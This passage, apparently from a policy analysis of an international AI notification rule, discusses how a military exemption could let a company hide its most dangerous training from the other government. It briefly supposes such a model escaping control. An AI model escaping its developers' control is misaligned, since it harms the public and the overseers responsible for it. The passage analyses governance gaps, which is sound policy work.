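The illustrative rule could exempt models that an army trains for itself but cover any model that a company also sells or uses for civilian work. If the Pentagon bought a version of a commercial model, the original would still require notice. The exemption would let a company avoid the rule by doing its most dangerous training under a military contract and keeping the resulting model out of its products. The other government would receive no notice of that model, and if it escaped, the first message about it would have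 to come through the incident channel.
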